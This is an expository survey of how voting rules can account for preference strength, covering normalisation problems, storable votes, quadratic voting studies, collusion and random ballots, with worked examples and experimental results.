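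Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a method "narrow" if it rescales people's preferences afresh for each decision. They show that every narrow statistical method can produce a cycle, recommending A over B, B over C and C over A. With only two options, such a method just counts how many people prefer each one, so if three people rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, each of those recommendations has a two-to-one majority.

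Narrow methods can also let an option that nobody wants decide the winner. Add an option C to the running example that is no better than A for the ten and far worse than either A or B for the ninety:

| | Value to each of the ten | Value to each of the ninety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 19 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

With C on the list, the gap between A and B on a scale from 0 to 1 is still 1 for each of the ten, but only 0.05 for each of the ninety. B wins by 10 to 4.5, although A would win by 90 to 10 without C. Whoever writes the list could therefore choose the winner. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post, notes that any normalisation that always reaches an efficient outcome depends on the listed options in this way and is vulnerable to lying, unless it makes one person a dictator.

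Rescaling for each decision can even leave everyone worse off. Suppose three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal makes two people better off by 1 and the third worse off by 3, with a different loser each time. After rescaling, every proposal passes by 2 to 1, and everyone ends up with 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. Adding the original strengths would have defeated every proposal by 3 to 2.

Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* makes a similar objection to several methods of choosing under moral uncertainty. In this setting, a person is unsure which moral theory is right, and the theories take the place of voters. The methods can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory the person finds at all plausible.

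### Equal variance and the problem of Bob

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer "broad" methods, which set each person's scale once for all the decisions that might come up. A broad method must still equalize some property of people's scales, and the range isn't an obvious choice. Amartya Sen pointed out that it is just as symmetrical to set each person's worst option at 0 and make their values for all the options add up to 1. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli asked why the maximum and minimum should matter rather than, say, the maximum and the mean.

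Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively favour making everyone's variance equal. Variance is the average squared distance between a person's values for the options and the mean of those values. They give two formal definitions of an "equal say", and variance is the only property they can derive from reasonable assumptions under both. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, whose author worked with them on the problem, is less enthusiastic and says the work "failed" in a certain sense.

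*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes what could go wrong if a powerful AI used this method. The AI knows exactly what everybody wants, scales everyone's preferences to the same variance and maximises the sum. Bob wants only one outcome and finds all the others equally worthless. According to the post, he would outvote billions of ordinary people, even if they all thought his outcome was the worst possible.

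The arithmetic supports this. Suppose there are *N* options and Bob gives his favourite a value of *h* and the rest 0. The mean of his values is *h*/*N* and the mean of their squares is *h*²/*N*, so his variance is

*h*²/*N* − *h*²/*N*² = *h*²(*N* − 1)/*N*².

Setting this equal to 1 gives *h* = *N*/√(*N* − 1), which is slightly more than √*N*.

Suppose someone likes half the options equally and dislikes the other half equally. If the gap between the halves is *k*, the variance is *k*²/4, so a variance of 1 gives *k* = 2. If *n* such people all dislike Bob's favourite and agree on an alternative, they lose a total of 2*n* when his favourite is chosen instead. Bob wins if √*N* > 2*n*, or equivalently if *N* > 4*n*².

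Against 90 opponents, he needs about 32,400 options. Fifteen separate yes/no decisions are enough, because they produce 32,768 combinations. Against 8 billion people, 68 decisions are enough.

Each opponent may have more than 2 to lose. If each cares equally about 20 separate decisions, the gap between their best and worst combinations is about 9. Bob then needs roughly 650,000 options to beat 90 such opponents, and 20 decisions produce more than a million options.

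The post adds that Bob also wins under two alternatives to variance that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose. He actually needs far fewer options under both, and under Sen's system too:

| What is equal for everyone | Bob's gain | Each opponent's loss | Options Bob needs against 90 opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | He always loses |
| Variance | About √*N* | 2 | About 32,400 |
| Average gap between two options | About *N*/2 | 2 | About 360 |
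| Average distance from the median option | *N* | 2 | More than 180 |
| Distance from the minimum to the mean (Sen) | *N* | 2 | More than 180 |

This objection applies to certain normalisations, not to weighting by strength itself. Bob may care no more about the outcome than anyone else does. His number is enormous because the normalisation scales up a very narrow preference until it has the same variance as everyone else's. A controller who knew the real strength of his preference would have no reason to do this.

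The result also depends on how unusual Bob is. Someone who hated Bob's favourite outcome and found all the others equally good would lose as much from it as Bob gained, and so would cancel him out. The post argues that ordinary people aren't like this, because a slight variation on a terrible outcome is usually almost as terrible. It also says that the problem doesn't arise when one person uses the method to weigh moral theories, partly because they are choosing between far fewer actions.

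### How much does it help to know strengths?

Some information about strength of preference is useful even without a common scale. In *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice*, Abramowitz, Anshelevich and Zhu (2019) work out how badly a controller can go wrong with different amounts of this information. They treat voters and candidates as points in space and measure how bad a candidate is for a voter by the distance between them. The best candidate is the one with the lowest total distance from the voters.

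Suppose the candidates are two possible sites for a library, one at each end of a street a kilometre long. Of the street's 100 residents, 51 live near the middle but slightly closer to the west end, and 49 live right beside the east end. The west end wins the vote by 51 to 49. Residents then have to walk a total of about 74.5 km, nearly three times the 25.5 km they would walk if the library were at the east end. Abramowitz and colleagues' worst-case ratio is exactly 3 for a controller who knows only which candidate each voter prefers.

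Strength of preference here is the ratio of a voter's distance from the farther site to their distance from the nearer one. A resident who is 200 metres from one site and 800 metres from the other has a strength of 4. Asking voters whether their strength is above a single threshold improves the worst case considerably, and the best threshold is 1 + √2, or about 2.4.

| What the controller knows about each voter | Worst-case cost compared with the best candidate |
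|---|---|
| Which candidate they prefer | 3 |
| Which candidate they prefer, but only if their strength is at least 2 | 2 |
| Which candidate they prefer, and whether their strength is above 2.4 | 1.83 |
| Which candidate they prefer, and their exact strength | 1.41 |

A controller can therefore do better by hearing only from people with fairly strong preferences than by hearing from everyone without knowing how strongly they feel. This gives some further support to the idea that an election can produce a better result when people with little at stake don't vote.

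The worst case with exact strengths is √2 rather than 1, because a ratio doesn't measure how much a person has at stake. Suppose half the residents live 0.29 km from the west site and 0.71 km from the east site, while the other half live beyond the east end, 0.71 km from the east site and 1.71 km from the west. Everyone has a strength of about 2.4, so the controller sees a tie. But each person in the first group would save only 0.41 km if their preferred site were chosen, while each person in the second would save 1 km. If the controller breaks the tie in favour of the west site, people walk about 41% further in total than they would to the east site.

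These results are less favorable to a small minority. With the threshold at 2.4, one of the best possible rules counts each strong vote as about 2.4 weak ones. Ten strong votes for B are worth 24, and A still wins with 90 weak ones. Under this rule, an intense minority facing a lukewarm majority needs more than 29% of the votes to win.

That is partly because Abramowitz and colleagues compare the total distance people walk, including the part they have to walk whichever site wins. If 90 people live almost exactly halfway along the street and ten live beside the losing site, the total is about 55 km for the winning site and 45 km for the losing one. The winner's total is therefore at most about 22% higher. In the running example, B's supporters would gain 2.2 times as much in total as A's, but gains alone don't show how large the difference is relative to the burdens people bear either way.

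Abramowitz and colleagues assume that voters report honestly how strong their preferences are. They defend this by noting that people often have to show that strength through sacrifices, such as giving time or money or staking their reputation in a committee.

### Should the larger total win?

Even if the controller could measure everyone's stakes perfectly, it might be wrong to let the larger total decide. One objection is that citizens should have equal political power. If one person's preferences have a strength of 20 on every issue and another's have a strength of 1, adding them up gives the first person 20 times as much influence for life.

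Giving everyone the same range across all issues would solve this, but a person whose life really was at stake in many decisions would get no more say than someone with little to lose. A controller has to choose between giving people equal influence and counting everything they have at stake.

Jeffers (2022), in *Impartiality and democracy*, thinks that vote-credit systems, which give people a budget of votes to spread across issues, entirely avoid the usual objections from equality, but he objects to them on grounds of impartiality. His objection overlaps with Jones's worry, because how much people personally want an outcome seems irrelevant if they are supposed to judge what is best for everyone.

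In *Political Quality*, Estlund rejects the demand for equality itself. He argues that better democratic procedures and outcomes can justify unequal input if the inequality increases input overall. Even if he is right, his argument isn't a reason to give the extra influence to the people who care most.

Kendall and Carey, in their 1968 reply to Dahl, deny that intense preferences should get "the green light" simply because they are intense. They think intensity matters because it affects how people will respond to a decision, and a system that obtains less cooperation than it could is unstable and defeats its own purposes. In their view, the most a well-constructed system can do is help each side correctly anticipate the other's response. They say the American system "probably rates an A+" on this for the Civil War, because John C. Calhoun had warned the Senate in 1850 that the agitation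 over slavery would end in disunion. This is an odd standard, since a country can meet it by correctly predicting a civil war that it then fails to prevent.

Their picture of politics also gives a different role to people with little at stake. Supporters and opponents of a change plead their cases before a "jury" of people who are neither involved in the issue nor affected by it. Jurors can be trusted to decide because they have nothing to gain, but weighting by strength would give them almost no influence for the same reason. If the ninety acted as a jury, the ten would need to persuade 41 of them to vote for B. This might not be hard, since each would give up only 1, but the ten would have to offer reasons as well as strong feelings.

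Kendall and Carey don't expect ordinary voters to work out how other people will react, and they think elections can't even reveal what voters themselves really want. They quote a description of members of Congress learning about competing needs through chats with constituents, lunches with officials and cocktails with lobbyists. Their view fits Kendall's later politics. According to *Willmoore Kendall and the Deliberate Sense of the Community*, a review of his work, he distrusted the American constitution in the 1930s but came to see it as a way for a community to govern itself through deliberation.

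Deliberation can reveal whether a strong preference rests on a false belief, which adding up strengths of preference can't do. But it relies on legislators hearing from the right people, and a lobbyist with money to entertain them may not represent the group with the most at stake.

### Which compromise do people prefer?

A sum also takes no account of how gains are distributed. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people share this indifference by comparing the sum with the Nash product, which multiplies the groups' gains and so favours more even outcomes. They asked participants to imagine that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals affecting three groups of equal size. In one scenario, the proposals would cut the cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

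| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Proposal two has the largest sum, but it gives the first group almost nothing. Proposal three has the largest product.

Participants chose the "best compromise" in 18 scenarios where the two methods disagreed. Each scenario came in four versions, about costs, waiting times, travel times or years of life. Some participants saw charts of the outcomes and others saw only the numbers.

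With charts, 67% to 76% of responses favoured the option with the largest product, and 11% to 18% favoured the one with the largest sum. Without charts, the figures were 54% and 17%. Someone choosing at random would pick each option a third of the time, so participants seem to have avoided the largest sum. They also preferred the product to a rule that maximises the smallest gain, and to versions of the sum with a penalty for inequality.

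The result without charts is harder to interpret. When the same option was best by both the sum and the product, only 42% of participants who saw no charts chose it, which suggests that many of them struggled with the numbers.

The two methods usually agree. Moore and colleagues found that the methods disagreed in 0.8% of scenarios generated from the values 1, 51 and 101, and in 17% of scenarios with values drawn at random from 1 to 101. In three existing datasets, on moral dilemmas, people's views of language and the choices a self-driving car might face, the methods disagreed in at most about 1.5% of cases.

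The survey shows that these participants, all U.S. adults, disliked compromises that leave one group with almost nothing. It doesn't show whether they would side with an intense minority, because the groups were the same size. Asking for the "best compromise" may also have encouraged people to choose an even split, which isn't available when the only options are A and B.

Moore and colleagues give a formula for groups of different sizes that weights each group's outcome in proportion to its size before multiplying. If everyone in the running example starts with 1 and adds their gain to it, A wins, and each of the ten would need a strength of more than 511 to change that. This threshold depends heavily on the starting amount. If everyone starts with 100, it falls to about 9.4, close to the 9 that the ten need to win when strengths are added.

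## Limited vote budgets: storable votes and quadratic voting

A controller must learn how strong people's preferences are before it can add them up. If it simply asks, and exaggerating carries no penalty, everyone claims the maximum and the sum becomes a head count. Suppose it asks everyone in the running example to rate their preference from 0 to 20. The ten truthfully answer 20. The ninety would answer 1 if they were honest, but a higher number can only help A, so they also answer 20. A wins by 1,800 to 200, which is the 90–10 vote with both sides multiplied by 20.

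Charging people for the effect of their claims would discourage this. Casella and Sanchez review schemes from the 1960s and 1970s in which people state what a decision is worth to them in money, then pay a tax or receive a subsidy that depends on how their statement affected the result. In the simplest version, a person pays only if their claim changes the winner, and the tax equals the net loss to everyone else. Honesty is then the best strategy for anyone acting alone, but two people acting together can cheat. If two of the ninety each claim 1,000, A wins by 2,088 to 200. A would still win if only one of them had claimed 1,000, so neither person has changed the winner and neither pays.

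A budget can discourage exaggeration without using money. Everyone gets the same amount to spend across several issues, so a person who exaggerates on one issue has less left for the others. Jackson and Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that, in theory, a controller who knows how often strong preferences come up can ration them. If a strength of 20 is typical of one issue in ten, each person may claim 20 on at most a tenth of the issues. As the number of similar issues grows, people end up telling the truth and the side with the larger total strength wins. As Casella and Sanchez point out, this requires many issues and a controller who knows the distribution of preferences. Storable votes and quadratic voting require neither, but their guarantees are weaker.

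### One bonus vote

The economist Alessandra Casella proposed storable votes in 2005. People vote on a series of yes/no decisions and choose how many votes to cast on each. Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006), in *An experimental study of storable votes*, describe a version for committees, in which each member has a fixed budget of votes to spread over the decisions. In the simpler version for large electorates, everyone casts one regular vote on each issue and has a single bonus vote to add to one of them.

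*Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2008) gives an example of the problem that storable votes could solve. A group of 55 people supports three proposals and a group of 45 opposes all of them, with preferences that differ in strength from one proposal to another. The last column shows the votes if everyone puts a bonus vote on the proposal they care about most.

| Issue | Strength of each of the 55 | Strength of each of the 45 | Total strength | Votes, including bonus votes |
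|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 165 to 45 | 110 to 45 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 110 to 90 | 55 to 45 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 55 to 135 | 55 to 90 |

Under majority rule, the 55 win all three issues, and they would keep winning however many issues were added. They wouldn't agree to trade votes either, because they already get everything they want. With the bonus vote, the side with the larger total wins every time.

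But 45 people out of 100 is nearly half. If *m* people in a group of *n* all put their bonus votes on the same issue, they cast 2*m* votes. If none of their opponents uses a bonus vote there, the opponents cast *n* − *m*. The minority wins when

2*m* > *n* − *m*, or in other words *m* > *n*/3.

So a perfectly united minority needs more than a third of the voters to win, even if the majority casts no bonus votes on the issue. In the running example, the ten have 20 votes against 90. Their strength of preference makes no difference, because each has only one bonus vote to express it with. They would need nine bonus votes each to win by 100 to 90, and only if none of the ninety used a bonus vote on the same issue.

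A well-organised majority can resist. If the 55 expect the 45 to put their bonus votes on issue 3, then 36 of the 55 can do the same and win it by 91 to 90. The 45 would then do better to switch to issue 2, where the 55 can cast at most 74 votes. Each side therefore wants to hide its plans, which is hard for a minority whose top priority is obvious.

The best place for a bonus vote also depends on how close each contest is. Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2010), in *Protecting Minorities in Large Binary Elections*, summarise what theory predicts in large electorates. If the two sides of every contest care equally and differ only in numbers, everyone should put their bonus vote on the contest they expect to be closest. The winners are then the same as under majority rule, which is fine because the larger side also has more at stake in total. If the two sides are equally popular but one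 cares more, people use the bonus vote where they care most. The smaller side then wins some contests, and total welfare nearly always rises. Real elections usually mix the two cases, and theory offers few predictions for the mixture.

Casella and Sanchez give a formula for the gain from a bonus vote in large electorates where nobody knows in advance which side will be more popular and both sides care equally on average. Suppose there are four issues, and each person's strength of preference on each issue is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Ranked from strongest to weakest, a person's four strengths then average 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Compared with majority rule, the bonus vote makes a voter's advantage over a coin toss 1.6 times as large on their top issue and 0.8 times as large on the other three. The total value of these advantages is proportional to 2 under majority rule (the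 sum of the four strengths) and to 1.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 1.2 = 2.24 with the bonus vote, a useful but modest improvement of 12%.

### Storable votes in the laboratory

Casella and colleagues tested the committee version in 11 sessions with a total of 167 students at Caltech, UCLA and Princeton. In all but one session, each committee had three members who opposed every proposal and two who supported every one. Each committee voted on two proposals, one after the other. Each member had one regular vote on each proposal, plus two bonus votes to use on either. The computer showed each member how much winning the current proposal was worth to them, from 1 to 100, and they earned that amount if they won. Members learned the value of the second proposal only after voting on the first.

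In some sessions, everyone on the same side placed the same value on a proposal, so they agreed about priorities. Theory then predicts that the two supporters cast six votes between them on the first proposal if its value to them is above 50, and two votes otherwise. The three opponents cast seven if they care a lot and five if they don't. The two supporters therefore win the first proposal, by 6 to 5, only when they care a lot and their opponents don't. They win the second, also by 6 to 5, if they saved their bonus votes on the first while their opponents cast seven. Each of these victories happens a quarter of the time. The second doesn't depend on how much anyone cares about the second proposal, so even in theory the votes track strength of preference only loosely.

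The results were close to the predictions. The two supporters won 22% to 26% of the time when they shared values, and about 15% of the time when each member had a separate value. Under majority rule they would never have won. Per person, they still earned only 32% to 44% as much as their opponents when values were shared, and 16% to 20% as much when values were separate.

Storable votes had a mixed effect on total welfare. On a scale where 0 is a coin toss and 100 is the best possible result, they scored 2 points higher than majority rule when values were shared, compared with a predicted gain of 7. When values were separate, the minority's victories in the five-person committee left storable votes 10 points below majority rule. In theory, this loss disappears in larger groups where the sides are nearly equal in size.

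Participants made many mistakes, but most cost them little. Members of the majority often put one bonus vote on each proposal, which is a poor strategy in theory. With shared values, doing this every time would cost a majority member about 8% of their expected earnings and a minority member about 50%. Minority members did it much less often.

The committee size also helped the minority. With two proposals and two bonus votes per member, a coordinated majority of more than 60% can win both by splitting its bonus votes evenly. Three members out of five is exactly 60%, just short of that threshold.

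### The 2006 student elections at Columbia

To get evidence from a larger electorate, Casella and colleagues attached a survey to the 2006 student elections in two schools at Columbia University. They asked voters to rate the importance of each two-candidate contest from 1 to 10 and to say where they would use a bonus vote if they had one. They got 276 usable responses from the School of General Studies, which had three such contests, and 502 from Columbia College, which had four.

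The bonus votes wouldn't have changed any result. The most interesting contest was for a College post in academic affairs, where one candidate led by 230 votes to 195 among the respondents. The trailing candidate's supporters cared more, with an average rating of 6.1 against 4.9, so their ratings added up to slightly more. But the bonus votes split only 38 to 30 in the trailing candidate's favor, which narrowed the 35-vote gap by eight. Most students had used theirs on the more prominent race for the executive board.

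One set of elections is weak evidence of what would usually happen, so Casella and colleagues simulated 10,000 electorates for each school by drawing respondents at random, with repeats allowed. They tried four assumptions about how students would use the bonus vote, including that students would use it as they had said in the survey. In the College, the less popular candidate won at least one contest in 11% to 29% of the simulations, depending on the assumption. Total welfare rose in 86% to 96% of those cases. In General Studies, where the two sides of the close contests cared about equally, the less popular candidate won at least one contest in about 15% of simulations. Total welfare rose in at most 72% of those cases, and when students voted as they had said they would, the average effect was slightly negative.

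The bonus vote helped most where the minority cared more, which is roughly the pattern one would hope for, but its effect was limited. In the academic affairs contest, the trailing candidate had the larger total in 40% of the simulated electorates but won only 9% of them when students used the bonus vote as they had said.

### Why the price of votes is a square

Storable votes let people concentrate their votes, but only coarsely. Quadratic voting is designed to make the number of votes a person casts proportional to how much they care. Casting *v* votes uses *v*² credits, so one vote uses 1 credit, two use 4 and ten use 100. Each extra vote uses more credits than the last, and people stop adding votes when the next one isn't worth the credits.

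Let *s* be a person's strength of preference, *q* the chance that one more vote changes the result, and *c* the value of a credit to that person if they spend it on something else. Buying *v* votes brings an expected gain of *qsv* and costs *cv*². The net gain is largest when the gain from a little more voting equals its cost:

*qs* = 2*cv*, so *v* = *qs*/(2*c*).

If *q* and *c* are the same for everyone, the number of votes each person buys is proportional to the strength of their preference. Each of the ten buys 20 times as many votes as each of the ninety, so B wins by 200 to 90, just as it does when honestly reported strengths are added up. Voters reveal how strongly they feel by how many votes they buy, so the method doesn't rely on them to report it truthfully.

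Only a quadratic price makes people buy votes in proportion to the strength of their preferences. If *v* votes cost *v*³, the same calculation shows that people buy votes in proportion to the square root of that strength. Each of the ten then buys only about 4.5 times as many votes as each of the ninety, and A wins by 90 to 45. If every vote costs the same, people who value a vote at more than its price buy as many as they can, and everyone else buys none.

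The original proposal uses real money, but most tests give everyone an equal budget of credits to spend across several issues. The value of a credit then depends on what else a person cares about. If votes have the same chance of mattering on every issue, a person with 100 credits should cast

10 × (strength on this issue)/√(sum of squared strengths on all issues).

Someone with a strength of 20 on this issue and 15 on one other should therefore spend 64 credits on 8 votes here and the other 36 on 6 votes there. This is another form of normalisation, with the drawback described in the last section. If all ten B supporters have these strengths, they cast 80 votes on this issue. If the ninety A supporters spend one credit each, they cast 90 votes and A wins, even though B's total strength is more than twice as large.

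The ten can do better by each putting all 100 of their credits into this issue. They then cast 10 votes each, or 100 in total, and beat ninety people who spend one credit each. But if the ninety spend two credits each, they get √2 votes each, or about 127 in total, and A wins. B wins only if the ninety spend less than about 1.2% of their credits on this issue.

This is still better for a small minority than a single bonus vote. The table assumes that every member of the minority spends their entire budget on one issue.

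| Minority's share of the group | One bonus vote each: the minority wins if fewer than this share of the majority use theirs here | Quadratic voting: the minority wins if the majority spend less than this share of their credits here |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 92% | 92% |
| 40% | 33% | 44% |
| 25% | Cannot win | 11% |
| 10% | Cannot win | 1.2% |
| 1% | Cannot win | 0.01% |

If there are ten issues and the ninety voters spread their credits evenly, they spend 10% on each, so the ten voters lose on every issue. Under quadratic voting with credits, an intense minority of this size can win only on an issue that the majority almost completely ignores.

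### The extremist who buys the result

The derivation above assumes that a vote has the same chance of mattering no matter who buys it. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl 2018) shows that this isn't true in equilibrium, but that quadratic voting still works in large groups.

Lalley and Weyl model *N* people who choose between two options and pay for votes with money. Each person's strength of preference comes independently from a distribution that everyone knows and that has a maximum for each side. They prove that quadratic voting approaches full efficiency as *N* grows, meaning that the expected loss from sometimes choosing the side with the smaller total strength of preference shrinks to zero as a share of what is at stake.

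If neither side has an advantage in advance, people buy votes almost exactly in proportion to the strength of their preferences. If one side expects to have the larger total strength, there can be an equilibrium in which nearly everyone still buys in proportion, but only a tiny fraction of a vote each. Very occasionally in this equilibrium, someone on the weaker side whose preference is close to the maximum possible strength buys enough votes to overturn the result alone.

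For example, if the most extreme opponent would pay up to $10,000 to change the result, they could buy 100 votes. If the favoured side's lead were much smaller than 100 votes, many less extreme opponents would also find it worthwhile to overturn it, so the lead couldn't last. If the lead were much larger, nobody could profitably overturn it. Votes would then have almost no chance of mattering, so people would stop buying them and the lead would shrink. The lead therefore settles near 100 votes, where only the most extreme opponents would find it worthwhile to overturn it.

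If a million people each buy a ten-thousandth of a vote, they get 100 votes for a total of one cent. The extremist has to pay about $10,000 to match them. Because the price is quadratic, the same number of votes costs far less when many people each buy a small share than when one person buys them all.

A group usually has no one extreme enough to cause this kind of upset. Lalley and Weyl show that the chance of a given person being that extreme falls roughly as 1/*N*², where *N* is the size of the group, so the chance that anyone in the group is falls roughly as 1/*N*. In a group ten times as large, the upset is about a tenth as likely.

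The theorem offers a real controller only limited comfort. Nobody would bother to buy a ten-thousandth of a vote, and the model leaves out the effort of voting, which greatly affected turnout under majority rule. The theorem also covers only a single decision paid for with money. If voters instead have a budget of 100 credits, nobody can buy more than 10 votes, so a lone extremist can't overturn a lead of 100. But Casella and Sanchez note that nobody had worked out the theoretical equilibrium for quadratic voting across several elections, which is the version they tested. They derive efficiency in that case by assuming that voters believe every extra vote is equally likely to matter. This assumption is probably wrong in theory, but it may be a fair description of how people think.

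### Four Californian propositions

The 2016 California survey tested both systems on the same four propositions. After excluding people who failed an attention check or gave unusable answers, Casella and Sanchez had 306 participants who each received one bonus vote and 313 who used a simplified form of quadratic voting. The second group chose one of four packages instead of buying votes with credits: four votes with a weight of 1, three with a weight of 1.2, two with a weight of 1.5, or one with a weight of 2. The squared weights in each package add up to between 4 and 4.5, so all four would take about the same number of credits under quadratic voting. To encourage participants to take the choice seriously, Casella and Sanchez promised $250 to an organisation supporting any proposition that passed.

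Neither system changed the result on any proposition. As in the Columbia study, the more informative figures come from simulations, here of 10,000 electorates for each group under four assumptions about how people vote. The table shows averages across the four assumptions. A surplus of 0 matches a coin toss, and 100% means the side with more points always wins.

| | Bonus vote group | Quadratic voting group |
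|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one minority victory | 35% | 30% |
| Surplus under majority rule | 71% | 94% |
| Surplus under the new system | 85% | 98% |
| Share of simulations with minority victories in which total welfare fell | 11% | 31% |

It is unfair to compare the 31% for quadratic voting with the figure for storable votes, because majority rule already captured 94% of the surplus in the quadratic group, which left little to gain and made it easy to lower welfare slightly. When Casella and Sanchez combined the two groups and ran both systems on the same people, welfare fell in 13% of the simulations with minority victories under quadratic voting and in 14% under storable votes. Quadratic voting also produced minority victories nearly twice as often, in 34% of simulations against 18%, although many of the extra victories brought only small gains.

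With the votes that participants actually chose, minority victories lowered welfare more often, in 28% of cases with the bonus vote and 36% with quadratic voting. Average surplus still rose. The bonus vote recovered 29% of the surplus lost under majority rule, and quadratic voting recovered 64%.

These gains are tentative. None of the differences in average surplus was statistically significant, and welfare was measured by the points that participants gave to each proposition, which they had no financial reason to report carefully.

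### Mistakes, money and collusion

About 40% of participants in the quadratic group chose to cast a single vote with a weight of 2, the heaviest available, while theory recommended this for only 24%, given the points they had assigned. Fewer than 10% chose to vote on all four propositions. In the other group, 74% put their bonus vote on their highest-rated proposition.

These mistakes could push a result the wrong way. In the bonus vote group, the immigration proposition lost narrowly under majority rule even though its supporters had the larger total. Its opponents also used more bonus votes, which widened the margin from 4 votes to 11. (The difference comes down to a few people, and Casella and Sanchez think it may be noise.)

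One remedy is to combine quadratic voting with an ordinary vote on every issue, which limits the damage from overusing the heavy vote. In simulations based on the quadratic group, this cut the share with minority victories from 30% to 19%, and the share of those that lowered welfare from 31% to 18%. Casella and Sanchez also simulated people who voted for their preferred side but chose at random how to use their bonus votes or packages. Average welfare was the same as under majority rule, so pure confusion loses the extra information but does no harm on average. Systematic mistakes are more worrying, especially if one side makes more of them than the other.

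Quadratic voting favors the rich when voters buy votes with money. In the formula *v* = *qs*/(2*c*), *c* is now the value of a dollar to the voter. If a dollar matters a hundredth as much to a rich person as to a poor one, the rich person buys 100 times as many votes for the same strength of preference, even though they cost 10,000 times as much in total. Giving every voter the same number of credits to spend instead of money removes this advantage.

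Collusion is harder to deal with, because under quadratic pricing votes are cheaper when more people split the purchase. One person pays 100 for ten votes, but ten people can buy one each for a total of 10. Anyone who can recruit nine friends, or register nine fake accounts, can therefore get ten votes for 90% less.

Groups that coordinate can also buy more votes than their members would separately. A person acting alone considers only their own gain, but if three people agree to buy votes for the good of all three, each buys three times as many. In the running example, A would win by 270 to 200 if the ninety formed groups of three and the ten didn't coordinate. If both sides coordinated perfectly, each of the ten would buy ten times as many votes and each of the ninety would buy ninety times as many, so A would win by 8,100 to 2,000. Perfect collusion therefore favours numbers over strength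 of preference, which quadratic voting is supposed to correct.

The standard reply is that such agreements are hard to keep. Each member would rather save their money and let the others buy the extra votes, and with a secret ballot nobody can check. This argument is convincing for ninety strangers but much less so for a family of three, and groups of three are enough here. Someone who votes through fake accounts doesn't need anyone else's loyalty, so whoever runs the vote also has to verify voters' identities.

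Storable votes are less exposed to this problem because a bonus vote counts the same whoever casts it, so a group gains no extra votes by splitting them among friends. Coordination still helps a side agree on where to use its votes. When Casella and colleagues let members of the same side exchange messages in the laboratory, their voting followed their strength of preference much more consistently, particularly among the minority.

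### From surveys to councils

Most of the evidence for quadratic voting outside the laboratory is about measuring opinion. *Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot et al., 2017) compared it with the usual survey scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and found initial evidence that quadratic voting gives a clearer picture of what the most intensely motivated people want.

A clearer picture of residents' preferences doesn't necessarily change decisions. Bassetti, Chen and Dias tested this with city councillors in Brisbane in *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*, an undated pilot that cites work from 2025. Residents answered questions about ten policy issues, either by quadratic voting with a budget of credits or on the usual agreement scale, and councillors received a summary of one type or the other. Bassetti and colleagues expected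 councillors who saw the quadratic results to follow residents' preferences more closely, but votes tracked those preferences about equally well in both groups, with slopes of 0.74 for the quadratic results and 0.71 for the usual scale.

The pilot included only about 25 councillors, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Councillors may also have distrusted the surveys or voted with their parties. The residents' credits were not binding, so the pilot doesn't show what would happen if the credits decided the result.

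Quadratic voting has had some use in actual decisions. Gitcoin's explainer *quadratic voting* lists the Colorado legislature, Taiwan's Presidential Hackathon and governance platforms for blockchain projects as examples, though Gitcoin has an interest in promoting such methods.

Other researchers are looking for ways to help minorities without asking anyone how much they care. *A weighted mechanism for minority voting in sequential voting* (Biard, Diss and Larabi, 2026) studies a pair of decisions in which people who win the first have less weight in the second. In one example, a project passes by 4 votes to 1, and each of the four winners then has a weight of 0.6 while the loser keeps a weight of 1. This gives people a reason to vote dishonestly, since one of the four can vote against the project, knowing that it will still pass by 3 to 2, and keep their full weight for the next decision.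 Biard and colleagues find that an intermediate weight often best balances limiting this kind of manipulation with raising total welfare.

For the ten in the running example, an intermediate weight wouldn't be enough. After losing by 90 to 10, they could win the next vote only if each of the ninety had a weight of less than one ninth. They would get the same extra influence even if they had barely cared about losing, and they would have to use it on the next decision, whether or not they cared about it.

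## Dividing control in proportion to numbers

Vote budgets rarely help a group as small as the ten in the running example. Dividing control in proportion to numbers gives them a tenth of it, regardless of how much they care. Depending on the method, they get a one-in-ten chance to decide, or a tenth of the decisions in a series, the money in a budget or the power to rule options out.

### Drawing one ballot

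For a single decision, a random ballot lets one voter, drawn by lot, decide. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, political equality, and majority rule*, calls this lottery voting. He argues that it is democratic and egalitarian because everyone has an equal chance to influence the outcome, even though it isn't majoritarian.

In the running example, B wins 10% of the time under the random ballot, so the expected total welfare is 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 90 = 101. Majority rule gives 90 and weighting by strength gives 200. The random ballot beats majority rule whenever the minority has the larger total, but it achieves only a small part of the possible gain, here 11 out of 110. If the ten cared no more than everyone else, the random ballot would give 82, which is worse than majority rule's 90.

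Strength of preference makes no difference if everyone votes, but it does if voting is costly, as in Krishna and Morgan's model. Under a random ballot, the chance that an extra vote changes the result is roughly the other side's share of the vote divided by the number of voters. With uniform costs and a large electorate, B then gets √(200/90), or about 1.5, times as many votes as A. B wins about 60% of the time, whereas under majority rule it would almost always win.

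A random ballot also gives nobody a reason to lie, since a vote matters only if the controller draws it. Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with at least three options and no ties in anyone's ranking, the random ballot is the only rule that treats voters alike, never rewards a lie and never picks an option that everyone likes less than another. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong, 2015) builds on this result.

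### When the majority is exactly indifferent

If the controller draws someone who is exactly indifferent, there is no choice to carry out. The usual solution is to put all the voters in a random order. The first voter keeps only their favourite options, the next keeps their favourites among those, and so on. An indifferent voter keeps all the remaining options, which leaves the decision to the next voter.

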